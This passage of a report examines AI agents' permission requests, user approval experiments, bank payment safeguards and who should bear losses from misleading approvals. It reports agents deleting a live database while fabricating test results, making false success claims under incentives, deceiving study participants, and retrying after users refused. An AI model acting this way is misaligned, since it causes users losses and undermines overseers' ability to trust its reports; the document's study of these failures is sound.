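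Among the reports that show whether the user could recover the files, 40% describe permanent loss of some or all of them, and another 29% describe recovery that took substantial effort. Most users noticed the damage immediately, but 10% noticed it only later, which would make it harder to trace the damage to a particular approval.

The researchers built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen their actual effects. Agents using it noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user, who could reject them. This suggests that some uninformative approval requests are avoidable, at least for files. A bank transfer is harder to undo once the money has gone.

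### What programmers read before they approve

A survey gives some evidence of how people normally treat permission requests, which complaints do not show. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. About a third had become less careful over time.

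Most (76.6%) checked requests more carefully when the agent asked to write, delete or gain greater privileges. This is sensible, but it relies on the request describing the action correctly. A request to delete customer records would not get the same scrutiny if it were described as a request to "clear temporary files".

In the full survey, 62.6% of respondents doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. This measures suspicion rather than proven falsehoods, but it weakens the argument that users believe whatever an agent writes. To check for themselves, 73.9% reviewed the agent's changes by hand and 67.0% looked at its reasoning or logs. Somebody paying a £4,000 invoice is less likely to have the skills for these checks, and reviewing a payment afterwards may be too late.

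Respondents described their own habits, and the survey may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions, so 47.7% may well overestimate the share who read carefully. Experiments are needed to test whether careful readers notice a harmful request.

### The missing evidence about individual losses

It is hard to find a public incident that includes a misleading request, an approval, a loss and a clear account of who paid. The well-known ones tend to lack at least one of these.

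In July 2025, a user of Replit, an AI programming service, reported that its agent had deleted a live company database. Xu and colleagues cite the case because the agent had also fabricated data and test results, which concealed its failures. The false test results misinformed the user, but he had not authorised the deletion, so the loss was not caused by a misleading request for approval.

According to Zhong and colleagues, a user of the programming tool Cursor switched off a protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had accepted a general risk but had not approved that deletion. The summary of the report mentions no false statement by the agent. Zhong and colleagues classified incidents by whether the files were recoverable, not by who bore the loss, so their study cannot show whether users like this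 one received any compensation.

One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees came closer to case 4, where the request shows one action and the agent executes another. The interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something the interviewee had not expected. The study reports no loss, and the interviewee may have misunderstood an accurate request.

These incidents show that each element of the invoice example occurs in practice, but not how often the elements occur together or who usually pays when they do.

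### Why there is no reliable rate

Researchers know exactly what happened in a test, but they choose tasks that are likely to go wrong. Public reports describe real losses, but people are more likely to write about a wiped drive than a small inaccuracy.

Dividing the 290 reports by the number of users would not give the rate of incidents. Millions of people use programming agents, and most incidents probably never reach a public forum. In 8% of the reports that covered the user's awareness, the affected user never found out, and security researchers uncovered the incident. The reports also concern files, so they provide very little evidence about payments.

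Agent providers could better estimate how often people approve misleading requests. They could compare a random sample of approved requests with the agent's records and the actions it executed, then publish the share that did not match. This would catch contradictions and many omissions, but not a false invoice that had fooled both the agent and the user. The companies' current figures on dishonest summaries and serious misbehaviour do not measure this share, because they do not isolate requests that a person approved.

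### Whether a false statement without intent is deception

Guo and colleagues call their results deception but do not attribute them to malice. They suggest that training rewards answers that look helpful and complete, and that agents treat error messages as small obstacles to work around. If they are right, an agent reports success out of something like habit, without planning to mislead the user.

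Xu and colleagues' definition seems stricter because it requires behaviour directed at a goal. But their AI judge decided whether the agent had misrepresented the facts it was given, which does not by itself show that the agent had a goal. The comparison between the paired tasks is better evidence of purpose. Both versions contained the same facts, so the rates should have been similar if agents were only misreading them. The average in tool-use tasks rose from about 10% without an inducement to 51% with one.

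This shows that incentives affect whether agents make false statements, as they often affect whether humans lie. It does not prove that the agents intend anyone to believe something false. A model trained to follow instructions might treat a reward for success as an instruction to report success. Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception when it monitored Mythos 5.1, but that finding would not rule out a false statement made to finish a single task.

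The user in the invoice example loses £4,000 whether or not the agent meant to deceive them. Intent may affect which legal claims are available, but preventing the loss depends more on whether the agent's log contained the truth. If the log shows that the agent guessed the payee, the provider could have compared the log with the request and stopped the payment. If the agent misread the invoice, its log would repeat the mistake, and the provider would have to check the account number against another source.

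## Experiments on whether people notice a harmful request

An approval request protects a user only if the user notices when something is wrong with it. In an experiment with more than 1,000 paid testers, about six in seven approved a clearly dangerous command. Clearer requests can reduce such approvals considerably, but people still approved about a quarter of the harmful actions in the main study of how to design them.

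### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 professional testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and a research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permissions.

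Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Together, the human approvers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

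Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% of the time for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. This suggests approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through fastest.

Anthropic published the study to justify a change to its product. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have used the classifier by default instead of asking the user. The testers were also not working on their own projects. People have little reason to protect files they know belong to a research company, so they may well be more careful at home or at work. But to match the classifier, they would have to be more than six times as likely to refuse a dangerous command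 as the testers were.

The classifier's 89% may slightly overstate how well it works. It missed 11% of cases here, but 17% of the 52 real cases in Anthropic's earlier test. It does not seem to score well by blocking almost everything, since Anthropic found in the earlier test that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless commands from employees' real work.

Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

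### What people approve in ordinary use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now approve 97% of permission requests, up from 93%. Most of those requests may be harmless, so a more informative figure is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They are evidently willing to refuse when the decision is one they want to think about.

Compared with permission requests, plans come up less often, describe the work in more ordinary language, and concern choices the user probably has an opinion about. A user may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they have noticed a danger. The 39% figure suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't show that they would catch a harmful step in one.

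Many users avoid individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver work on time rather than growing trust in the software. One of their interviewees had refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach. The interviewee could no longer tell whether it was staying within the limit they had tried to set. If refusing doesn't reliably stop the agent, users have less reason to consider each request carefully.

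### When the agent misleads the person using it

In Anthropic's study, the request displayed the dangerous command and the tester only had to recognise it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Are You Sure?*, asking 303 people to complete tasks with AI agents that were secretly working against them. Each participant did three of nine scenarios, which included choosing a job candidate, writing a medical report and answering email. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

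Each participant received one of three kinds of warning:

| Warning | Noticed something wrong |
|---|---|
| A general notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A small reminder beside each of the agent's answers | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the work when an answer looked suspicious | 25.0% |

Of the participants given only the notice at the start, 2.7% could correctly explain what had happened. Most of the group did not remember the notice.

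The paper's numbers are inconsistent. It gives group sizes of about 100 each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. It also reports that 85 people, or 28% of the total, noticed an attack, a figure that probably reflects each person having three chances to notice one. The exact percentages are doubtful, but even at 28%, most people did not notice an attack in any of their three tasks.

The interrupting alert helped most where participants could easily check the agent's work. In the cover letter task, the share who noticed the deception rose from 6.3% with the initial notice to 40% with the alert. In the travel task, which required them to compare itinerary details, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Some participants who missed the deception said the warnings made them trust the system more, because a system with warnings seemed well designed. An agent provider that adds a general warning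 to every request could therefore make its users less suspicious.

Technical knowledge did not help participants notice the harmful request. Those with advanced computing expertise noticed it 6.8% of the time with the initial notice, compared with 9.6% for everyone else, a small difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants who had said beforehand that they were good at spotting problems with AI did about as well as those who had not.

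Among people who distrusted the agent during the task, 23% noticed something wrong, compared with 7% of the others. Li and colleagues treat this as evidence that a sceptical attitude protects users, but noticing an error may also have made people trust the agent less.

### Checking finished work

Expertise did seem to help when people had to check the agent's work itself. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The programmers knew these checks covered only basic functions. Before handing over the code, they could read it, test it or question the agent.

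Programmers found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. Beginners succeeded 17% of the time, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. In 34 of the 43 failures, the programmer rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

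The task mattered even more than the programmer's skill. Participants fixed the defect in 75% of attempts at the easiest task and 8% at the hardest. Someone who misses a problem that 92% of others miss probably wasn't unusually careless.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Programmers caught half of the hidden defects right after a task in which the automatic checks had failed, but only one in 11 if they had done one correct task in between. The size of this drop is very uncertain because there were so few attempts. But if the estimate is even roughly right, reminding users of a past mistake would not keep them alert through dozens of harmless requests.

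### Designing a request around its consequences

Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies individual invoice records into a file, then asks the user to approve sending it to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a user who sees only this request can't tell that the file contains the invoice records they wanted to keep private.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, use this example to explain their Cumulative Consent Ledger, a screen that connects the pending action to the steps that led to it. It follows four principles:

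- **Restate the user's intent.** The request quotes the user's original instruction word for word, so the user need not remember it.
- **Show the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from a record of what the software is about to do, not from the agent's description. If any of them changes after the approval, the system checks again.
- **Put the consequence together.** One sentence explains what the action will do in light of the earlier steps. In the example, it states that the agent built the attachment from individual invoice records and would send it to the auditor.
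- **Let the user check every claim.** Each part of the sentence links to the events behind it, and missing evidence appears as missing.

The researchers tested the ledger on 80 volunteers, each of whom decided whether to approve 12 requests. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. The volunteers were in four groups of 20, and each group used a different design.

| Design | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
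|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so only comparing them shows whether it helps to organise the facts around consequences. After statistical adjustment, harmful approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger may well be better, but the study is too small to establish that. When the problem depended on a chain of several steps, there were seven harmful approvals out of 30 with each design.

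The participants also expected harmful requests, because half of the requests they saw were harmful. In ordinary use, harmful requests are much rarer, so people would probably look less closely, and refusing legitimate requests would matter more. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful and people behave as they did in the study. Over 10,000 requests, people using the ledger would stop about 31 more harmful actions than people using the short description, but they would also block about 580 more legitimate ones. That could be a good trade-off for bank transfers but a very bad one for renaming files.

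People may also believe a well-organised explanation when it is wrong. Hossain and colleagues cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which a display that helped people find an agent's errors faster also made them falsely confident. The ledger links its claims to evidence for this reason, but the researchers have not yet tested whether users would catch an incorrect summary.

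In the £4,000 invoice example, the design could expose some falsehoods but not others. In case 3, where the agent guesses the payee, the request would have to state that the agent found no stored account and chose the closest name. In case 2, the request could state that the account number came from an emailed invoice and differs from the one the user paid last time. The ledger would help little in case 1, because the user supplied the false account number and the ledger would show that the agent followed the instruction.

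Hossain and colleagues also let the system behind the ledger block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two small AI models, the number of harmful actions carried out fell from 52 to 6 for one and from 58 to 7 for the other, out of 120 attempts each. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The researchers suggest leaving clear violations to the software and asking people mainly when the evidence is incomplete. That would reduce the number of requests but leave people with the most difficult ones.

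### Rules that users write in advance

Another way to avoid repeated requests is to let users set rules beforehand, such as "never delete anything". Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as trying to buy a $25 airport lounge pass or read private messages.

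One group reviewed each action individually and blocked 60% of the seven excessive ones. A second group reviewed only the actions that an AI model referred to them, which included all seven, and blocked 54%. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only 40%. The difference from the first group remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the second did not.

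The rules failed to protect people mainly because most of them left the decision to the user. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually agreed when the agent asked. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, the user had personally approved 133. All three groups nevertheless reported feeling in control.

It is unclear why people who had written rules approved more of what they saw. They may have assumed that anything reaching them had already been screened. The participants also had no real money or messages at stake. Not every approval was a mistake. An agent that offers to call the airport to confirm a flight exceeds its instructions, but the user may welcome the offer. A user who understands such a request and accepts it has changed the instructions, which is different from approving a payment to a stranger in the belief that it will go to a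 supplier.

The requests in this study described each action accurately in plain language. People who had to decide on every action refused most of the excessive ones, whereas Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The tasks and participants differed too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast is consistent with the view that people make better decisions when they can understand the request.

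### Checking the payee's name and the payment details

Banks have worked on the same problem for longer. In the UK, they use a payee name check, Confirmation of Payee, to tell customers before a payment goes out whether the name they entered matches, nearly matches or doesn't match the name on the account. The service now covers more than 99% of UK payments, according to the Payment Systems Regulator.

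The Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021) examined the service's effect after the largest banking groups had introduced it. Which? points out that, in the regulator's data, fewer of the relevant scams sent money to firms with the service, but more sent it to firms without it. Some of the fall was therefore probably due to fraudsters moving to unprotected accounts. According to Vixio, the regulator still concluded that the service had reduced accidental misdirected payments and prevented a larger rise in scams. The service now covers nearly every payment, so fraudsters have fewer unprotected accounts to move to within the UK.

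In case 2, the check is useful if the agent enters the real supplier's name with the fraudster's account number, because the bank will report a mismatch. But the user benefits only if the agent passes the message on. In case 3, the check could fail completely, because the agent might pick a stranger with a similar name and enter that stranger's name and account number. The two would match, and the bank has no way of knowing that the user meant somebody else.

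A rule that the UK inherited from the EU deals with changes to the payment itself. When a customer has to authenticate an online payment, the bank must show them the amount and the payee, and the resulting approval code must work only for that amount and payee. Lawyers call this dynamic linking, and the signed payment mandates that some companies have proposed for AI agents apply a similar idea to the user's instructions.

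Dynamic linking is well suited to case 4, where the agent shows the user one payment and sends the bank another. The bank's screen would display the payment the agent had ordered, so the user could reject it. If someone altered the order after the user had approved it, the code would fail even if the user noticed nothing. But the rule does not stop people from approving a payment they misunderstand. Mr R and Mr T both lost money after confirming payments on screens that named the merchant and the amount.

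### Warnings and a way out

Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) tested warnings in a simulated banking app in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*. The 8,958 UK adults who completed the experiment each decided on three payments, one of which was a scam. They earned more by making the genuine payments and avoiding the scam. The researchers varied whether the app warned about every payment or only risky ones, whether the warnings emphasised what the customer could lose, and whether the app offered prominent buttons to cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank.

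| App design | Paid the fraudster | Genuine payments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Warnings aimed at risky payments | No clear change | 65% |
| Ordinary warnings with the extra buttons | About 10% | About 43% |
| Warnings aimed at risky payments, with the extra buttons | 4% | 50% |

The buttons made the biggest difference. Warnings about losing money reduced the share who paid the fraudster by only about a fifth. When the scam came third, after two genuine payments, the warnings had no clear effect, but the buttons still worked. Akesson and colleagues suggest that some people already distrust the fraudster but need an easy way to stop. Saving a payment for later also removes the time pressure that many scams rely on.

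The extra buttons also led people to abandon genuine payments. This effect may be smaller in real life, since the participants knew from the start that some payments might be fraudulent. Even with ordinary warnings, they completed only 57% of the genuine payments, a rate too low for any bank to accept. The participants also had no fraudster on the telephone telling them to ignore the warning, as happened in many complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

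Most AI agents could easily adopt this design. A request to pay £4,000 could include one button to call the supplier on a number already on file and another to delay the payment until tomorrow. The agent would have to accept a cancellation without immediately trying another way to make the payment.

Figures from real banks are less informative than the experiment. NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025) reports that customers of the Australian bank abandoned A$48.5 million of payments in two months after receiving alerts. Some of these payments were presumably genuine, and some customers may have paid the fraudster another way. There was no comparison group, so the figure does not measure how much fraud the alerts prevented.

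Banks can also weaken their warnings by using them too often. Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a report for the Payment Systems Regulator, recommends fewer warnings, aimed at riskier payments, because people tire of them and learn to click past. It draws partly on the experiment by Akesson and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation. In a survey that Finextra reported, only a third of UK adults said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying.

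### Delaying the payment

Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to an extra 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to investigate. Frontier Economics did not evaluate this change. Three-quarters of respondents to the Finextra survey doubted that such delays were effective, but the survey measured only their opinions.

The Philipps' case suggests both the value and the limits of a delay. After Barclays refused to send the last £250,000, the couple took another week to accept that they had been deceived, so a 72-hour hold would have ended while they still wanted to pay.

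A delay may work better against an AI agent's mistake, because no fraudster is talking to the user in the meantime. If an invoice is not due for two weeks, holding the payment overnight does almost no harm and gives the real supplier time to confirm its account number. A delay is much less useful to somebody trying to complete a house purchase that afternoon. Axiom Economics also stresses that slowing down legitimate payments has a cost, so it makes little sense to delay them all.

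### What counts as careless

These experiments make it hard to call someone careless just for approving a harmful request. Most of Anthropic's testers approved one even though they knew somebody was evaluating their work. Li and colleagues attribute the failures in their study to people's mistaken ideas of how AI agents work, "not user carelessness".

A mistake can be common and still be careless, as when most drivers on a road are speeding. The testers could have read the dangerous command, and an employer who pays someone to check commands is entitled to expect more than a reflexive click. This is a reasonable argument for ordinary negligence, but UK customers lose their right to reimbursement only through gross negligence. It would be odd to describe what six people in seven do as falling far below normal care.

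The circumstances of the request should matter more than the fact that the user approved it. A user has a weak excuse for approving "this account does not belong to your usual supplier" without checking when it is the only request of the day, but a much better one for approving a harmful line of code after 50 harmless requests. The agent provider decides how many requests to send and what they contain, so it should not be able to cite the user's fatigue as evidence of negligence.

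Ignoring an alert is not conclusive either, because three-quarters of the people who received the interrupting alerts in Li and colleagues' study still noticed nothing. A user who switches off permission checks, by contrast, has deliberately accepted some risk. How much risk they accepted still depends on what the provider told them and how tiresome it had made keeping the checks on.

### Which approvals are worth asking for

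The benefit of a request depends on how likely the action is to be harmful, how large the loss would be, and how likely the user is to notice:

expected saving = chance of harm × chance of noticing × size of loss

Suppose one £4,000 payment in 1,000 is going to the wrong account. If the user would notice 13.6% of the time, each approval request saves an average of 54p. If the user has already seen 50 other requests and would notice only 5% of the time, it saves 20p. If the request were clear enough for the user to catch 76% of errors, as with the Cumulative Consent Ledger, it would save about £3. These rates come from very different experiments, so the sums are only illustrative, but they show that a clear request can save many times as much as an unclear one.

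The formula leaves out how each request affects the user's attention to later ones. An agent that asks before opening a harmless file uses up some of the attention the user will need when it later asks to pay an invoice. The request about the file may therefore do more harm than good, even though it takes only a second to answer.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing the user a plan before any consequential work starts, then asking again only when a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. This fits the evidence that users reject many plans but few individual commands. The agent provider would have to identify such steps reliably. Salerno and colleagues suggest that requests should state whether the user can undo the action, which would help people save their attention for actions they can't undo.

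For actions that are easy to undo, reviewing the result may be better than asking in advance. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied 17 developers and found that they mostly gave agents small tasks, which made the work easier to check afterwards. The user could also review the deletion of temporary files afterwards if the agent moved them to a folder from which the user could restore them. The £4,000 payment could not be handled this way, so the agent should ask for approval of it separately, particularly when it has found no stored account for the supplier.

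## Legal and economic arguments about who should pay

The fraudster has usually disappeared with the money by the time anyone argues about a misleading request. The Chicago Fed's *An examination of the fraud liability shift* assumes this about card fraud and concludes that one of the innocent parties must bear the loss. That party is the cardholder unless a law or private agreement shifts the loss to someone else. Arguments for shifting the loss, or for leaving it where it is, are mostly based on consent, the cost of prevention, loss spreading, fault or profit.

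### Consent and the choice of an agent

*Philipp* was decided on the principle that the person who consents bears the loss. That principle works best when other people have to act on the consent. A bank could hardly process payments if any order might later prove invalid because of what the customer had believed. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) makes a similar point about legal agents. If principals could keep the good bargains their agents made and disown the bad ones, nobody would want to deal with an agent.

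American cheque law offers an argument for holding users responsible even for payments they never saw. When an employee who handles a firm's cheques forges an endorsement, the employer normally bears the loss because it can choose and supervise its employees, as Facciolo explains in *Unauthorized Payment Transactions and Who Should Bear the Losses*. The user of an AI agent likewise chose the agent, connected it to an account and decided what it could do without asking. But an employer can check a bookkeeper's references and review the ledger, while a user can't inspect an AI model or change how it words its requests.

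The main objection to relying on consent is that a deceived person approves a false request just as they would a true one. If whoever approves a request bears the loss, the provider has no financial reason to make the agent's requests accurate. Agency law addresses this problem by making human agents pay when they exceed their authority. In Riedl and Desai's example, an agent who was told to spend up to $100 but spends $150 must cover the extra $50. An AI agent has no money, so a person or company would have to pay instead.

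Riedl and Desai expect existing safeguards to catch many mistakes. A chargeback can often reverse a card payment, and sellers' systems reject orders that the buyer can't afford. Neither helps a user who can afford £4,000 and has sent it by bank transfer. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers several ways to make users responsible, but questions whether human review is practical when agents make hundreds of decisions across a network.

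### The cheapest cost avoider

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that, besides doing justice, accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents, prevention, insurance and administration, according to *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Schäfer and Schönenberger, 1998). This suggests putting the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm at the least expense. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) turned the idea into a test for courts. Judges would have to decide only which party was better placed to weigh a precaution's costs and benefits and act on the result, not whether the precaution was worth its cost.

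Suppose an agent sends its 10,000 users 100,000 approval requests a year in total, of which 1,000 are harmful. Each harmful request costs the user £500 if approved. If users catch 13.6% of the harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, they stop 136, approve 864 and lose £432,000. The provider could spend £100,000 a year on a safeguard that stops three-quarters of those 864, which would cut users' losses by £324,000, to £108,000.

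The safeguard is clearly worth buying, but the provider's own costs depend on the liability rule:

| Liability rule | Provider's cost without the safeguard | Provider's cost with it | Does the provider buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users bear all losses | £0 | £100,000 | No |
| Provider bears all losses (strict liability) | £432,000 | £208,000 | Yes |
| Provider pays only if it lacks a reasonable safeguard (negligence) | £432,000 | £100,000 | Yes |
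| Provider bears half | £216,000 | £154,000 | Yes |
| Provider bears a fifth | £86,400 | £121,600 | No |

The provider saves money by buying the safeguard once it bears more than about 31% of the losses, so it doesn't have to bear the whole loss.

The result changes if users can check cheaply. Suppose users catch 95% of harmful requests by spending a minute, worth 20p, comparing each account number with an earlier invoice. Checking all 100,000 requests costs £20,000 and leaves £25,000 in losses, for a total of £45,000. Adding the safeguard would cost another £100,000 and save only £18,750. Users are now the cheapest avoiders, and bearing the loss gives them a reason to check. If the provider had to pay instead and users went back to catching 13.6%, the provider would buy the safeguard and the total cost would be £208,000.

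In this example, careful checking is cheaper than the safeguard as long as each check costs less than about £1.83, or nine minutes of the user's time. Each user has only ten requests a year to check. A programming agent might send that many in a morning, so users could be the cheapest avoiders of loss when an agent makes occasional payments, while the provider could be when it sends a stream of commands.

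Courts in real cases do not have these figures. According to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, the economist Mario Rizzo considers the search for the cheaper avoider so uncertain that he prefers strict liability, under which courts need not attempt it. *Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry* questions whether any one party is the cheapest avoider of card fraud, since prevention requires many companies to coordinate. Another legal scholar, Ronald Mann, offers a useful presumption, according to Facciolo. Mann thinks the rules for modern payment systems assume that design changes reduce losses most effectively and that only the system's operator can make them. This seems even more likely to be true of AI agents, whose providers control both the software and the approval screen.

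### Whether bargaining or insurance could solve the problem

If users and providers could bargain freely, the liability rule might not matter. In the first example, the safeguard would save each user an average of £32.40 a year and cost £10 per user. If users bore the losses, they could pay the provider to install it. Economists call this Coasean bargaining, after Ronald Coase.

In practice, 10,000 strangers don't negotiate with a software company over who bears a loss. Levitin (2011), in *Private Disordering*, argues that card payments also involve too many participants for such a bargain. Instead, the most powerful companies set the rules, and the loss often falls on whoever is least likely to leave when costs rise, even if that party can do little to prevent fraud. In a commentary, Levitin (2015) adds that people buy security as part of a payment product with many other features. Likewise,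 someone choosing an AI agent will probably compare what it can do and what it costs, and is unlikely to know what share of harmful requests it stops.

Defenders of private contracts reply that regulators know even less. *Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry* argues that an outside public body is unlikely to design a better prevention strategy than the parties themselves. Gillette and Walt (2008), in *Uniformity and Diversity in Payment Systems*, suggest that people might prefer a small menu of payment methods with different default rules on risk. Agent providers could similarly offer a cheaper agent without a refund guarantee and a more expensive one with it. This would suit a business that can compare the terms better than a consumer who learns what they mean only after losing money.

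Private rules have sometimes worked well. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, credits the spread of chip cards in the United States to a private "liability shift", which made merchants and card issuers that did not adopt the chips liable for the resulting fraud. The card networks could impose this rule on businesses that depended on them, but users have no comparable power over an agent provider.

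Insurance could make up for some of this weakness. An insurer covering all 10,000 users would expect to pay out £43.20 per user without the safeguard and £10.80 with it, so it could charge less to cover agents with the safeguard, or even pay for the safeguard. But insurance can also remove a provider's reason to buy the safeguard. If the provider is liable for everything but pays the same premium either way, it saves £100,000 by not buying it.

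### Spreading the loss

A small business may struggle to absorb a £4,000 loss. If one user in 10,000 loses that amount each year, a provider could refund it by charging every user 40p more a year. This is the argument for putting the loss on whoever can spread it most widely. Geistfeld, in *Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts*, traces the modern discussion to a 1961 article by Calabresi. Calabresi complained that "risk distribution" could mean several things, including spreading losses, using resources efficiently and distributing wealth fairly.

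Loss spreading alone does not determine who should pay, since a bank, an agent provider and an ordinary insurer can all spread losses. It also does not prevent losses. *Assessing the Insurance Role of Tort Liability After Calabresi* argues that high transaction costs, catastrophic losses and correlated risks make liability less effective as insurance. Correlated risks are a particular problem for AI agents. Car accidents happen mostly independently, but a faulty update could make an agent choose the wrong payee for thousands of users at once. A small provider might then be unable to pay any of them in full.

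According to Facciolo, the legal scholars Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin combined loss spreading with other aims. They favoured making the bank strictly liable for an invalid payment if only the bank could have reduced the loss. If the customer could also have taken precautions, Cooter and Rubin would divide the loss under a fixed rule, with a low limit on the customer's share. They wanted to exclude arguments about negligence because those arguments are expensive.

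### Fault, strict liability and shared fault

Many people would start with a simpler principle, that whoever behaved badly should pay. This treats a careful provider differently from a reckless one, which strict liability does not. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for negligence in 1947. A person is negligent if

B < P × L

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. Schäfer and Schönenberger read this as a comparison between the cost of extra care and the harm it would prevent. In the first example, the safeguard costs £100,000 and prevents £324,000 of losses, so a provider that did without it would be negligent.

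In theory, negligence and strict liability both lead the provider to buy the safeguard. The remaining £108,000 falls on users under negligence and on the provider under strict liability. Negligence also gives a provider less reason to consider whether its agent should do a task in the first place. Schäfer and Schönenberger imagine an activity worth 100 to the person who carries it out. Reasonable precautions cost 80 and still leave expected harm of 30 to others. Under negligence, the person takes the precautions, keeps the remaining 20 and continues, although society loses 10 overall. Under strict liability, the person would also have to pay for the harm of 30 and would stop.

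Either rule works only if victims claim. Rubin argues in *The Code, the Consumer, and the Institutional Structure of the Common Law* that the costs of going to court often stop consumers from suing, and that companies usually outspend those who do. If only one victim in five claimed, the provider in the example would expect to pay £86,400 without the safeguard, so it would have no financial reason to spend £100,000 on it. Strict liability would have the same problem, but probably to a lesser degree, because victims would not have to prove what the provider did wrong.

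Shared fault is meant to give both sides a reason to be careful. Under comparative negligence, a court divides the loss according to how much each party's carelessness contributed. This seems fair if the agent wrote a vague request and the user ignored an obvious warning, but it makes the outcome depend on how much blame judges assign to the user for clicking "approve". If courts usually put 80% of the blame on the user, the provider would bear only 20% of the losses and would again save money by going without the safeguard.

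### Profit from the activity

Another argument for strict liability is about fairness. Keating, in *Enterprise Liability* (1997), explores the idea that a business that creates risks for its own benefit should pay for the resulting accidents. An agent provider earns money from every user whose invoice payments go to the right place, and some misdirected payments are a predictable part of the same business. It seems unfair for the provider to keep the income while a few unlucky users bear the losses.

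The main difficulty is that nearly everyone in the £4,000 example benefits. The bank earns money from accounts, and the user saves an afternoon of paperwork. The provider would also pass on the cost of refunds, so careful users would pay a little more to cover careless ones. Profit is therefore a better reason to spread predictable losses across all users than to charge a particular company for a particular mistake.

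### Moral hazard on both sides

The cost of moral hazard among users depends on how much loss their care was preventing. If users stopped checking altogether, losses would rise to £500,000, from £432,000 if they had been catching 13.6% of harmful requests or from £25,000 if they had been catching 95%. Making customers bear a small share of the loss, as the UK's £100 excess does, gives them some reason to keep checking. Mann thinks they have other reasons too, such as the trouble of reversing a payment and doubt that the bank will reimburse them. There was no sign of widespread carelessness in the first year of UK reimbursement, although few customers knew about the rule.

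A rule that releases providers from liability when a user approves an action is meant to protect the user's right to decide, but it gives providers a moral hazard too. Each extra request costs them almost nothing and gives them another defence, so they benefit from asking even when the requests wear users out. Suppose a provider adds so many requests that users catch only 5% of the harmful ones, the rate among Anthropic's testers who had already answered 50 or more. Losses would rise to £475,000, and the provider would still pay nothing.

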